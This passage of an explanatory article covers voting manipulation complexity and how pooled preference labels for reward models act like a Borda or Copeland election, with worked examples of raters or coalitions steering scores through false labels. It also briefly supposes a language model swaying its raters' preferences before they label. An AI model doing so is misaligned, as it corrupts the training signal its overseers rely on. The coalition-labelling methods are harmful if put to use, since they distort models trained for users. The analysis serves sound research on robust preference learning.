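# Voting manipulation complexity and whether a model could steer pooled preference labels

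## Voting rules, strategic votes and computational hardness

Computational social choice, a field between computer science and economics, studies how groups turn many people's preferences into one decision and how much computation each step takes. One of its older questions is how hard it is for a voter who could gain by lying to work out which lie to tell. Under some voting rules, that calculation may be too hard to carry out.

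Voting manipulation matters for artificial intelligence because developers use judgements pooled from many people to train and rank language models. This pooling resembles an election, and someone who can shift the result can shift the model trained on it. Whether the difficulty of calculating a manipulation offers any protection depends on details of the voting problem, so those come first.

### Voting rules

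A voter is anyone whose preferences count towards the decision. Candidates can be people, tax rates, or two answers from a chatbot. A ballot is a voter's submitted ranking of the candidates from best to worst, which may differ from the voter's true preferences. A profile is the set of all ballots, one per voter, and a voting rule turns a profile into a winner or a joint ranking. Four voting rules matter most here.

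- **Plurality** gives a candidate one point for each ballot that ranks it first, and the candidate with the most points wins.
- **The Borda count** gives a candidate one point for each candidate it outranks on each ballot. With four candidates, a first place is worth three points and a last place nothing.
- **Copeland's rule** compares the candidates two at a time. A candidate earns a point for each rival that a majority of voters rank below it, and usually a fraction of a point for a tie.
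- **Single transferable vote**, also known as instant runoff, works in rounds. Each round removes the candidate with the fewest first places and passes those ballots to their next choice, until one candidate remains.

### Strategic votes

In *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, Conitzer and Walsh give a small example of a voter who gains by voting falsely. Three voters choose among candidates a, b and c by plurality, with ties broken alphabetically. Voter 1 ranks a first and voter 2 ranks b first. Voter 3 likes c best, then b, then a.

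| Voter 3 ranks first | Votes for a | Votes for b | Votes for c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c (honest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | a, on the tie-break |
| b (false) | 1 | 2 | 0 | b |

Voter 3 gets the worst of the three outcomes by voting honestly and the second best by casting a false ballot. Casting a vote that differs from one's true preferences to get a better outcome is called manipulation, a technical term that implies no moral judgement.

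The Borda count has the same weakness. *Strategic Manipulation in Elections* (Singh and de Raaij, 2026), a set of Harvard lecture notes, gives an example in which two voters rank four candidates b, a, c, d and a third ranks them a, b, c, d. Candidate b wins by 8 points to 7. If the third voter moves b from second place to last, b falls to 6 points and a wins. Jean-Charles de Borda answered critics of this flaw by saying that he meant the rule for honest men.

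A rule is strategyproof if no voter, in any profile, ever gains by misreporting. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows how few rules qualify. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved it for voting systems in which chance plays no role, and Mark Satterthwaite published his own proof in 1975. Suppose that there are three or more candidates, that voters may hold any ranking of them, and that the rule is deterministic and always returns a single winner. Then at least one of the following is true:

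- one fixed voter's favourite always wins;
- some candidate cannot win whatever the ballots are;
- some voter, in some profile, gains by lying.

Hardly anyone would accept a rule with either of the first two properties, which leaves the third.

Each condition is needed. With only two candidates, majority vote is strategyproof, because a false ballot can only help the candidate the voter likes less. Strategyproof rules also exist when preferences are restricted. If the candidates lie along a line, as tax rates do, and every voter likes candidates less the further they are from that voter's favourite point, then choosing the median voter's favourite is strategyproof. Randomness helps only to a limited extent. As Conitzer and Walsh report, Gibbard showed in 1977 that a strategyproof rule with a random element must be a lottery over rules in which at most one voter's ballot matters and rules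 in which at most two candidates can ever win.

Conitzer and Walsh list several harms of strategic voting, though some writers doubt that it does much damage. One of these harms carries over directly to AI training. Once voters misreport their preferences, nobody can tell from the result how popular a losing candidate really was. This matters more for a dataset whose whole purpose is to record what people prefer than for an election, which still produces a winner.

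Voting theorists keep three kinds of interference apart:

- Manipulation is casting a vote that differs from one's true preferences to get a better outcome.
- Bribery, the subject of *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?*, is changing other voters' ballots at a cost.
- Control is changing the structure of an election, such as its set of candidates, without touching any vote.

### What NP-hardness means

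A computational problem is a question with blanks to fill in, and each way of filling them gives an instance. Computer scientists call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the instance's size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have a fast method. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a "yes" answer comes with evidence that a fast method can check, whether or not a fast method can find it. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, illustrate the difference with Sudoku, where solving a puzzle can be slow but checking a finished grid takes seconds.

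A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the theory of computing blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of searching Facebook for 300 users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300. Tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to this one, so a fast method for any of them would yield a fast method for all.

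To prove a problem NP-hard, researchers show that a known NP-hard problem can be translated into it. *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1987) does this for a chairman who wants candidate c to win a plurality election and may add candidates to split the opposition. The paper starts from Hitting Set, the problem of finding at most K people who between them include a member of every group in a collection of overlapping groups. The people become the candidates the chairman may add, and each group becomes a voter who supports c's leading rival but would switch to any member of that group who stood. To overtake the rival, c needs all of these voters to switch. But each added candidate also takes a vote from c, and if the chairman adds more than K, a third candidate catches up with c. The chairman therefore has to solve Hitting Set to choose the right candidates,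 and a method that always did so quickly would solve every problem in NP quickly.

All of this assumes that P and NP are different, which most computer scientists believe but nobody had proved by early December 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence at 96 per cent. He had lowered it from 97 to 95 after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how long the hardest instances must take to solve, and raised it by a point when the two companies proved an algebraic analogue of the claim that P and NP differ. Because of the refutation, some wording in older voting papers is out of date, as they often equate NP-hard with "needs exponential time". The hardness theorems need only the weaker assumption that P and NP differ.

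NP-hardness also describes only the worst case. It rules out a method that is fast on every instance, but a method could still be fast on nearly all of them. Bartholdi and colleagues chose every voter in the Hitting Set election to encode the puzzle, and their proof does not show how often real electorates look like that. They acknowledged that NP-completeness (the property of being both NP-hard and in NP) "does not say whether a specific instance is difficult". Typical-case hardness is a separate, stronger property, and a claim about it has to state the distribution the instances come from.

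A problem's worst-case hardness can differ widely from its difficulty in practice. Engineers routinely solve large instances of satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, with a technique called conflict-driven clause learning. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Lance Fortnow predicted that the algorithm behind the recent refutation, though important to worst-case theory, will never beat that technique on practical problems. There is still a case for starting with the worst case, because, as *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (2008) points out, there is no need to ask how often a problem is hard if it is in P.

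### The manipulation problem

The idea that computational hardness might protect an election from manipulation comes from Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989). *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* states strategic voting as a yes-or-no problem: given the candidates, one named candidate p, and the ballots of all voters except the manipulator, can the manipulator cast a ballot that makes p win? For any rule whose votes can be counted quickly, the problem is in NP, since anyone can check a proposed ballot by adding it to the others and counting. Later work studies coalitions of manipulators, whose votes are chosen jointly.

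The problem has five assumptions built into it, and it helps to number them.

1. The attacker knows the other votes.
2. The attacker knows the voting rule.
3. The attacker's aim is to make one named candidate win.
4. The number of candidates may grow without limit.
5. The attacker controls ballots but not other people's preferences.

Assumption 1 is rarely true, but Bartholdi and colleagues justified it as the cautious choice when designing a defence. If the calculation is too hard for an attacker who sees every ballot, it should be no easier for one who sees fewer. However, a proof that manipulation is easy with full information does not show that a real attacker, who has to guess the other ballots, could do it.

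Assumption 2 also covers details such as tie-breaking. Conitzer and Walsh describe cases in which changing only the tie-breaking procedure turns the problem from easy to NP-hard. This makes some sense, because a lone voter can only matter when the count is close to a tie.

Assumption 3 is less restrictive than it seems, because a voter who wants the best available outcome can ask the question about each candidate in turn. It fits badly, though, when the attacker has no particular winner in mind and would settle for raising or lowering a whole set of scores.

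Hardness for a single voter depends entirely on assumption 4. Three candidates allow 6 possible ballots, five allow 120 and ten allow 3,628,800, so with a handful of candidates a computer can try every ballot and count the result each time. Bartholdi and colleagues pointed this out themselves. Twenty candidates allow more than two quintillion ballots, which is too many to try in practice.

Assumption 5 leaves persuasion out. The other voters' opinions are fixed before the attacker starts, and nothing the attacker does can alter them.

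Bartholdi and colleagues compared their aim to cryptography, where a message should be easy for the authorised reader to read and hard for an eavesdropper. They acknowledged that they fell far short of this aim, because they would have preferred a rule that was reliably hard to manipulate but thought such a result was beyond the complexity theory of the time. They also agreed that good shortcuts might exist even for an NP-complete problem, and said it would be very interesting to find some.

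### Preference labels and reward models

A preference label records which of two responses to a prompt a rater judged better. The rater is a person, often paid for the work, and the responses usually come from a language model. Developers collect many thousands of these labels and use them to train a reward model, usually a neural network, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a score.

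The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, it sets

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent, and a lead of three points gives about 95 per cent. Fitting adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. If ten raters compare A with B and seven choose A, the best-fitting lead for A, taking that pair alone, is the natural logarithm of 7/3, or about 0.85. If one of the seven switches to B, the lead drops to about 0.41.

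A real reward model computes every score from the same parameters, so a label on one pair can change the scores of responses that no rater has compared. The developers then train the language model to produce responses that score well, which is how the raters' choices shape its behaviour.

Computational hardness may protect such a pool. A model could give a practically unlimited number of responses, so assumption 4 looks safer here than in most elections. Computing a strategic vote is NP-hard under several voting rules, including the Borda count once two voters act together, and under suitable conditions the pooled labels amount to a Borda count. In 2008, *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* recorded the view that NP-hardness can stop attacks by software agents, which have neither human intuition nor the computing power to solve hard problems. The point about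 intuition is less convincing now that language models find proofs that mathematicians had failed to find, and the point about computing power only ever applied to the worst case.

The other assumptions fit less well. Raters do not normally see one another's labels, which makes an attacker's task harder than assumption 1 allows. Assumption 3 is doubtful because someone who wants a model to flatter its users, for example, needs flattering responses to score a little higher in general and does not need any one response to come first. A language model that talks with its raters may violate assumption 5 if it can change their preferences before they label anything.

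## Pooled preference labels as a Borda election

Raters often disagree about which of two responses is better, and a reward model has to turn their conflicting labels into one score per response. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to these labels applies a voting rule. If raters compare every pair of responses equally often, that rule is the Borda count.

### Why the fitted scores follow the Borda order

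Take one prompt and a fixed list of responses, and suppose that raters compare every pair N times. Write wins(i, j) for the number of labels that prefer response i to response j, and σ(t) for 1 / (1 + e^−t), the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry model. The logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded labels is

sum over all ordered pairs (i, j) of wins(i, j) × log σ(r(i) − r(j)).

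Fitting looks for the scores r that make this sum as large as possible. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, which gives one equation per response:

total wins of i = N × (sum over every other response j of σ(r(i) − r(j))).

The right-hand side is the number of wins the fitted model predicts for i. The best-fitting scores therefore make each response's predicted wins equal its actual wins.

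Suppose i has a higher score than k. The model predicts more wins for i than for k against any third response, because σ rises with the difference in scores. It also predicts that i wins more than half of the N comparisons between i and k. So i has more predicted wins in total, and therefore more actual wins. By the same reasoning, responses with equal scores have equal wins. The scores and the win totals therefore rank the responses in the same order.

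If every rater labels every pair of responses according to a personal ranking, a response gets one win from each rater for every response that rater ranks below it. Its total number of wins is its Borda count.

In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace the equation between actual and predicted wins to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results, which Bradley and Terry were among those to rediscover later. These early authors assumed that their statistical model was correct and that every competitor had a true strength to estimate.

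*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when feedback is pooled from people who want different things, the fit combines their labels by Borda count. The result applies to any hidden context, the paper's term for something that affects a label but never reaches the reward model, such as the rater's identity. In the paper's example, a company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its customers. Most of them have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. The low-income students lose much more than the majority gains, but the fit can't account for this because a label records which response a rater prefers and not by how much.

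Siththaranjan and colleagues also studied a public Anthropic dataset in which half the labels are for helpfulness and half are for harmlessness. They tested reward models on pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels preferred the harmful response for 52.4 per cent of the prompts, and one trained only on the harmlessness labels did so for 3.7 per cent. A model trained on both sets did so for 25.1 per cent, a compromise that neither set of instructions specified.

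### A profitable false label

Suppose 100 raters label every pair among three responses. Of the raters, 55 rank the responses a, b, c and the other 45 rank them b, a, c.

| | Wins for a | Wins for b | Wins for c |
|---|---|---|---|
| All raters honest | 55 + 100 = 155 | 45 + 100 = 145 | 0 |
| 11 of the 45 falsely prefer c to a | 55 + 89 = 144 | 45 + 100 = 145 | 11 |

The 45 raters who like b best see it finish ten wins behind a. They have already labelled b above a and cannot do so again, but they can falsely label c above a. Each false label takes one win from a, so ten produce a tie and an eleventh puts b first. The raters can work this out with one subtraction, and c is much too far behind for the false labels to put it first.

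Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, explains that under the Borda count, the choice between two options can depend on how many others each voter ranks between them. The 11 raters move c between b and a, which makes their preference for b over a look stronger than it is.

The example uses win counts because the honest labels have no finite best fit. Response c never wins, and no finite score gives it zero predicted wins, so fitting pushes its score down without limit. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty for large scores, which keeps the scores finite without changing their order. Once the 11 raters have lied, a finite best fit exists, and b's score is about 0.018 higher than a's. The fitted model then predicts that b beats a slightly more than half the time, although 55 of the 100 labels on that pair prefer a.

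A majority can also gain by lying. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which two people rank three colours red, green, blue and three people rank them blue, red, green. Red comes first with 7 pairwise wins to blue's 6 and green's 2, although most of the group likes blue best. If two of the three blue supporters ranked red last, blue would win by 6 to red's 5.

### Why an isolated pair is safe

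Raters cannot gain by mislabeling if they only ever compare a with b. The lead for a then depends only on how the labels on that pair divide. Whatever the other raters do, a rater who prefers a can raise its lead only by labeling it as better, because there is no third response to rank between a and b. This is the two-candidate exception to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that the theorem covers learned voting rules as well as hand-written ones, so using a neural network to combine the votes does not extend the exception to three candidates.

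The argument for two options also assumes that raters want the response they prefer to lead by as much as possible. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of manipulation by a rater who cares about the size of a score. Three raters mark a response out of ten. One thinks it deserves a 3 and expects the others to give it a 6. An honest 3 produces an average of 5, but a false 0 brings the average down to 4, which is closer to what this rater wants. Taking the median instead of the average removes the incentive. Preference labels are cruder than marks out of ten, but raters can manipulate them in the same way. A rater who thinks a is only slightly better than b, but expects a to win by a large margin, might label b as better to keep the lead small.

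Another condition is that nothing else affects the two scores. A real reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters, so raters may still have a reason to lie even when each prompt has only two responses. The theorems on strategic raters deal with this case of linked scores.

Some developers also collect more than two responses per prompt. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) quotes OpenAI's 2022 description of its method, in which each rater saw four to nine responses at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

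### When the rule is not quite the Borda count

Raters seldom compare every pair equally often. Halpern and colleagues give a version of the theorem for when developers draw both responses in a pair at random from some distribution. The fitted scores then rank each response by its chance of beating a response drawn from the same distribution, so comparisons against frequently drawn responses count for more.

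This can undo the manipulation in the example. Suppose c comes up a tenth as often as a or b, so raters produce ten labels comparing a with b for every label comparing a with c. If 11 per cent of the labels comparing a with c are still false, a returns to first place with a lead of about 0.18. The manipulation only works when the response in the gap is common.

Not every dataset comes from random draws of this kind. Stanford's *Aggregation* warns that developers may collect extra labels on long or controversial responses, and that different groups of raters may label different pairs. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, fitting it gives the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true label frequencies, with each pair's mismatch weighted in proportion to how often raters compared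 that pair. Whoever decides which pairs to compare can therefore change the order of the responses without changing any labels. Voting theorists call this control, and adding near-copies of a response is another form of it.

Other developers collect several labels on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Xiao and colleagues proved that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to majority choices ranks the responses by Copeland's rule. In the example, a beats both rivals, b beats only c, and the 45 raters cannot change a's wins. They already vote for b against a, and even if all of them falsely reported preferring c to a, a would still win that vote by 55 to 45. Copeland's rule therefore stops this attack, though it is not strategyproof in general.

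To save money, developers often ask only one rater about each pair. That rater's label is then the majority choice, so the Borda count and Copeland's rule give the same order. Xiao and colleagues proved that in this case the fit gives the highest score to any response that beats all the others, and they offer this as one reason preference training works well in practice. But their result concerns the majority among the labels, which can differ from the majority among the raters. In the example, with one random rater per pair, b would come first 45 per cent of the time even if every rater were honest.

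A single label also becomes more powerful. Suppose one of the 55 raters labels the pair a and b, and one of the 45 labels the pair a and c. If the second rater falsely prefers c, each response has one win, so the fit gives all three the same score. That false label removes a's lead, but the rater had to be assigned the right pair by chance.

### How labels differ from ballots

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) compares an election with preference training step by step, and several differences between them affect how easily someone could steer the result.

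A ballot that ranks ten candidates settles 45 pairwise comparisons, while a preference label settles one. Each rater sees only a small part of the data, and two raters may not see the same part. This limits how much one dishonest rater can do. However, a rater's labels don't have to form a consistent ranking, so a rater can prefer a to b, b to c and c to a.

That freedom makes an attacker's calculation much easier. Suppose a coalition wants response p to come first, knows all the other labels, and will label every pair once per member. Its members label p the winner of every comparison it appears in. Each of their other labels gives a win to one of two rivals, and each rival can receive a known number of wins before it overtakes p. Distributing these wins so that no rival exceeds its limit is a network-flow problem, similar to checking whether a team can still finish top of a league, and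 computers can solve it quickly. The problem becomes NP-hard when the coalition has to submit full Borda rankings, so the hardness depends on the ranking format.

Some developers do ask for rankings, but usually of so few responses that a computer can try every order for a single rater.

An election also has a fixed list of candidates. Dai and Fleisig treat every combination of a prompt and a response as a candidate, so the list is infinite and raters see only samples from it. Conitzer and colleagues discuss several other ways to define the candidates, including as probability distributions over responses and as all possible settings of the network's parameters. Even with an infinite supply of responses, if raters compare only a handful for each prompt, the election on that prompt has too few candidates to make a single voter's calculation hard.

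Halpern and colleagues note that a reward model has to generalise to responses and prompts that its raters have not seen, and from those raters to a wider population of users. It does this by giving similar responses similar scores, which can override the vote. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied reward models whose score is a weighted sum of a response's features. They constructed a case with six responses and two features in which every rater prefers one response to another but the fitted model ranks the two the wrong way round, an error that no standard voting rule would make. The response that everyone prefers has slightly less of the first feature, and the other comparisons lead the model to give that feature a large weight. In models like this, win counts are only a rough guide to the scores, for attackers and honest raters alike.

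The last difference is that an election produces a winner, while preference training produces a policy, a model that gives each possible response some probability. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues describe, training multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(β × score), then rescales the results to add up to one. β sets how strongly training favours high scores. Stanford's *Aggregation* describes a similar link to the Borda count for direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the policy on the labels without a separate reward model.

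Dai and Fleisig argue that strategyproofness matters less when there are very many candidates and the outcome is a set of scores. The example gives some reason to doubt this. With honest labels, a leads b by about 0.20. If the starting model produces a and b equally often, a's share of the two after training is 55 per cent when β is 1 and 88 per cent when β is 10. With β at 10, a single false preference for c over a cuts a's share to about 86 per cent, and 11 cut it to about 45 per cent. The first nine false preferences would not change the result of an election with one winner, but each one reduces how often the trained model produces a.

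## Computing a strategic ballot, alone and in a coalition

The raters in the last example needed only one subtraction to work out which false answer to give. Voters who rank many candidates need a longer calculation, and its difficulty depends on the voting rule, how many of them act together and whether their votes count equally. Researchers have determined the worst-case difficulty for most common rules. Most of the hardness results require full rankings, unequal weights or a very long list of candidates, which preference labeling usually lacks.

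### The greedy algorithm

Bartholdi and colleagues gave a short algorithm for a lone voter who knows all the other ballots and wants candidate p to win.

1. Rank p first.
2. For the next place down, look for any remaining candidate that could stand there without stopping p from winning.
3. If there is one, put it there and go back to step 2. If there is none, give up, because no ballot makes p win.

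Computer scientists call such a method greedy, because it fills one place at a time and never revisits a choice.

Suppose six voters have ranked four candidates under the Borda count. Two voted b > d > a > c, one voted a > c > b > d, two voted c > a > b > d, and one voted d > b > a > c. A seventh voter, whose true ranking is a > b > c > d, wants a to win outright.

| Seventh ballot | a | b | c | d | Result |
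|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet cast | 10 | 11 | 8 | 7 | b leads |
| a, b, c, d (honest) | 13 | 13 | 9 | 7 | a and b tie |
| a, d, c, b (false) | 13 | 11 | 9 | 9 | a wins |

Ranking a first brings it to 13 points. Second place is worth two points, which would bring b level with a, so b cannot go there, but d can because it reaches only 9. Third place is worth one point and brings c to 9, and b comes last with nothing added. The algorithm could also have put c second and still produced a winning ballot.

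The algorithm never has to undo a choice if the voting rule meets two conditions. The rule must give every candidate a score and elect the candidate with the highest score. The scores must also be monotone, meaning that x's score must not fall if a voter changes a ballot and x still outranks every candidate it outranked before. x's score therefore depends on which candidates are ranked below x, not on their order, so the voter can test x in a position before filling the positions below it.

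To see why this is enough, suppose the algorithm gives up even though a winning ballot exists. Let u be the unplaced candidate that the winning ballot ranks highest. If the algorithm placed u next, only the other unplaced candidates would be below u, and the winning ballot also ranks all of them below u. By monotonicity, u's score would be no higher than on the winning ballot. Candidate p is at the top, so its score would be at least as high as on the winning ballot. Since p beats u on the winning ballot, p would still beat u, so the algorithm could have placed u, which contradicts the assumption that it gave up.

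With n candidates, the algorithm needs at most n² score calculations. For 20 candidates, that is 400 calculations, compared with more than two quintillion possible ballots. Plurality, the Borda count and Copeland's rule all meet the conditions, as does maximin, which scores a candidate by its worst result in any pairwise contest. Mixing these rules doesn't make manipulation hard. Bartholdi and colleagues point out that a rule that adds a third of the Borda score, a fifth of the Copeland score and two-sevenths of the maximin score is still easy to manipulate.

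A rater who judges pairs can compute the algorithm's ranking and then label each pair to match it. If the pooled labels amount to a Borda count or Copeland's rule, computational difficulty therefore doesn't protect them from a lone rater who knows the other labels. The rater can also leave the work to software. *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?* (2007) notes that an expert has to program a voting strategy only once and can then copy it to any number of voters. Researchers have since trained neural networks to cast strategic votes.

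### Rules that defeat the greedy algorithm

The algorithm fails when the order of the other candidates affects a candidate's score. This happens under the second-order Copeland rule, which chess federations have used to break ties. A candidate's second-order score is the sum of the Copeland scores of the candidates they have beaten.

Suppose x has beaten y, and the last voter's ballot will settle a tied contest between y and z. Ranking y above z gives y another win, which also raises x's second-order score, although x has not moved on the ballot. The voter can no longer test one place at a time, because ranking the remaining candidates may change the scores of those already placed.

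Bartholdi and colleagues proved that manipulating this rule is NP-complete by translating satisfiability into an election. In their version of satisfiability, every condition lists three settings of true-or-false variables, and at least one of the three must hold. The election has these parts:

- Each variable becomes two candidates, one for "true" and one for "false". The two are tied with each other, so the last voter decides which of them wins.
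- Each condition becomes a candidate that has beaten exactly the three candidates for its three settings.
- Candidate p is three second-order points ahead of every condition candidate and level with them on the ordinary Copeland score.

A condition candidate gains a point for each of the three opponents it beats that wins its own tied contest. If all three win, the condition candidate's score equals p's. So p wins outright only if every condition candidate has at least one of its three opponents lose. If an opponent's loss means choosing the variable setting that opponent represents, the voter has to find settings that satisfy every condition. With 50 variables, there are more than a quadrillion ways to settle the ties.

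This proof does not require ballots to be rankings. The tied pairs have no candidates in common, so a rater could settle each pair with a single label and would face the same problem. But the hardness result applies only when one prompt has a long list of responses and the developer uses second-order scores, which are not part of fitting a Bradley–Terry model.

Single transferable vote is the best-known rule that is hard for one voter to manipulate. Conitzer and Walsh credit the 1991 proof to Bartholdi and Orlin, and add that the problem stays NP-hard under any tie-breaking method. *Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates*, by Conitzer and Sandholm, gives a small example of the difficulty. Five voters rank b, p, a, four rank a, b, p, and four rank p, a, b. Four more voters want p to win.

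| What the four voters do | First-round votes | Eliminated | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rank p first | p 8, b 5, a 4 | a | b beats p by 9 to 8 |
| Two rank p first, two rank a first | p 6, a 6, b 5 | b | p beats a by 11 to 6 |

Candidate p loses when all four voters support it but wins when two of them support a rival instead. Step 1 of the greedy algorithm is therefore a mistake here, because a voter may have to help one rival to eliminate a more dangerous one.

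An NP-hard manipulation problem can still be solved in practice when there are few candidates. Conitzer and Walsh describe a method for a lone voter under single transferable vote whose worst-case running time is proportional to the number of voters times 1.62 to the power of the number of candidates. For 20 candidates that power is about 15,500, which is easily manageable. For 100 candidates it is about 10²¹, so the method is no longer guaranteed to finish in a practical amount of time, though it may still do so on a particular election.

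Single transferable vote counts first places, but a pair label does not record which of many responses a rater would rank first. A developer would have to collect rankings to use the rule.

Other elimination rules come closer to preference training. Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues (2014) proved in *Complexity of and Algorithms for the Manipulation of Borda, Nanson’s and Baldwin’s* that computing a strategic ballot is NP-hard for a lone voter under both Baldwin's and Nanson's rules. Baldwin's rule repeatedly removes the candidate with the lowest Borda score and recounts, while Nanson's removes every candidate below the average score in each round. If raters compared every pair equally often, a developer could run Baldwin's rule by fitting scores, dropping the lowest response and refitting to the remaining labels. The results cover voters who submit full rankings, so they don't show how hard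 the problem is for a rater who can label each pair freely. They also require many candidates, and a prompt with a handful of responses has too few.

### Two voters under the Borda count

Under the Borda count, computing a strategic ballot is easy for one voter, but computing ballots for two voters working together is NP-hard. Two voters who want p to win will both rank it first, but they must also give points to its rivals without their combined ballots pushing any rival past p.

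Davies and colleagues give a small example, here with p's rivals renamed x, y and z. Two voters have cast the ballots (z, x, y, p) and (y, z, x, p). A coalition wants p to win or at least tie.

| | x | y | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the coalition votes | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| After p, x, y, z twice | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| After p, y, x, z and p, x, z, y | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

One more ballot brings p only to 3 points, so the coalition needs at least two members. Two ballots bring p to 6, which leaves room for x to gain 3 points, y 2 and z 1, or 6 in total. Two ballots also give the rivals exactly 6 points between them, so each rival must gain all the points it has room for.

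The greedy algorithm extends naturally to a coalition by having the members take turns, each ranking p first and then the rivals from weakest to strongest. The first member votes p, x, y, z, which brings all three rivals to 5 points. Each rival can now receive only one more point without overtaking p, but the second member's ballot must give one of them two. The coalition has a winning pair of ballots, and its members can cast them in either order. But whoever votes first must look ahead and rank a stronger rival above a weaker one (either y above x or z above y).

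In general, the two members must find two orderings of the rivals that together give each rival a prescribed total of points. Work on scheduling had already shown that this problem is NP-complete. Davies and colleagues encoded it as a Borda election, and Betzler, Niedermeier and Woeginger independently did the same in *Unweighted Coalitional Manipulation Under the Borda Rule Is NP-Hard*. The second proof needs only three voters outside the coalition, so the difficulty comes from the number of candidates, not the size of the electorate.

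Betzler and colleagues doubted that real elections look like the ones in their proof. They traced the construction back to a puzzle about dividing numbers into groups of three with equal sums. Their formula turns a puzzle with nine numbers between 10 and 20 into an election in which p has 480 rivals, not counting the dummy candidates that the proof also needs. The room for extra points must also run out exactly, and only after many rivals are counted, which they thought unlikely in practice.

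An earlier result limits the protection further. Zuckerman, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2009), in *Algorithms for the coalitional manipulation problem*, proved that taking turns needs at most one more voter than the smallest coalition that could win. In the example, taking turns succeeds with three ballots, although two would be enough.

Their proof looks at the strongest rivals, which the method always ranks at the bottom. No set of ballots can give these rivals fewer points in total, so if a coalition of a given size can make p win, p's total must be above their average. Taking turns also keeps these rivals' totals close together, so the highest is not far above the average, and one extra ballot is enough to put p ahead of all of them. For maximin, Zuckerman and colleagues proved the weaker guarantee that a similar method needs a coalition at most twice the smallest size that can win.

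If the smallest winning coalition has k members, the problem is hard only for a coalition of exactly k, because a smaller one cannot win and a larger one can win by taking turns. NP-hardness therefore protects an election only from attackers who have exactly as many votes as they need and cannot recruit one more. Even these attackers may succeed in practice, as Davies and colleagues found shortcuts that identified the smallest coalition in 99 per cent of their test elections.

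Raters who judge pairs do not face this difficulty, because their labels do not have to form a ranking. At one point in the example, x, y and z each have room for one more win. No ranking of the three gives each of them one win, but a rater who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x does. Two raters are then enough for p to draw level, even though the first one did not look ahead. For larger cases, the network-flow method from the previous section finds the right labels quickly whenever they exist.

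Copeland's rule, which applies when the developer keeps only the majority's choice on each pair, is similar. Conitzer and Walsh list it as easy for one voter to manipulate and NP-hard for two. With pair labels and an odd number of raters, the coalition only has to choose the winner of each pair close enough for it to decide, so that every rival wins fewer pairs than p, which is also a network-flow problem.

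### Unequal votes

Some elections give voters different weights. A shareholder with 500 shares, for example, casts the equivalent of 500 identical ballots. Weights can make manipulation NP-hard even with only three candidates.

The simplest proof uses the veto rule, in which each voter votes against one candidate and the candidate with the fewest vetoes wins. It starts from PARTITION, an NP-complete problem that asks whether a list of whole numbers can split into two groups with equal sums. Conitzer and Walsh take a list whose sum, W, is even and build an election with candidates a, b and c:

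- One voter outside the coalition has weight W − 1 and vetoes a.
- For each number w in the list, the coalition has a member with weight 2w.

The coalition wants a to win. Candidate a already has W − 1 vetoes, so b and c must each receive more. The coalition's weights are all even, so b and c each need at least W. The coalition has a total weight of 2W, so it must give exactly W to each. It can do this only if the original numbers split into two groups with equal sums.

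Two lists that both add up to 8 show the two cases. The outside voter has weight 7 in each.

| List | Coalition's weights | Most even division | Vetoes for a, b, c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 2, 1 | 6, 4, 4, 2 | 6 + 2 and 4 + 4 | 7, 8, 8 | a |
| 3, 3, 2 | 6, 6, 4 | 6 and 6 + 4 | 7, 6, 10 | b |

The same translation works for any list. If no equal split exists, one of the two groups adds up to at most W/2 − 1, so the rival it vetoes receives at most W − 2 vetoes and finishes ahead of a. The coalition's problem is therefore NP-hard.

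Conitzer and Walsh report that with weighted votes and three or more candidates, every rule that awards points by position, including veto, is NP-hard for a coalition to manipulate, except plurality and its equivalents. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that the same problem is NP-hard for single transferable vote with three candidates, and for Copeland's rule and maximin with four.

However, the proof needs very large weights. To solve PARTITION when the numbers are small, go through the list and keep a record of every sum that some group of the numbers so far can reach. For 3, 3, 2, the record begins with 0 and grows as follows:

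- after the first 3: 0, 3
- after the second 3: 0, 3, 6
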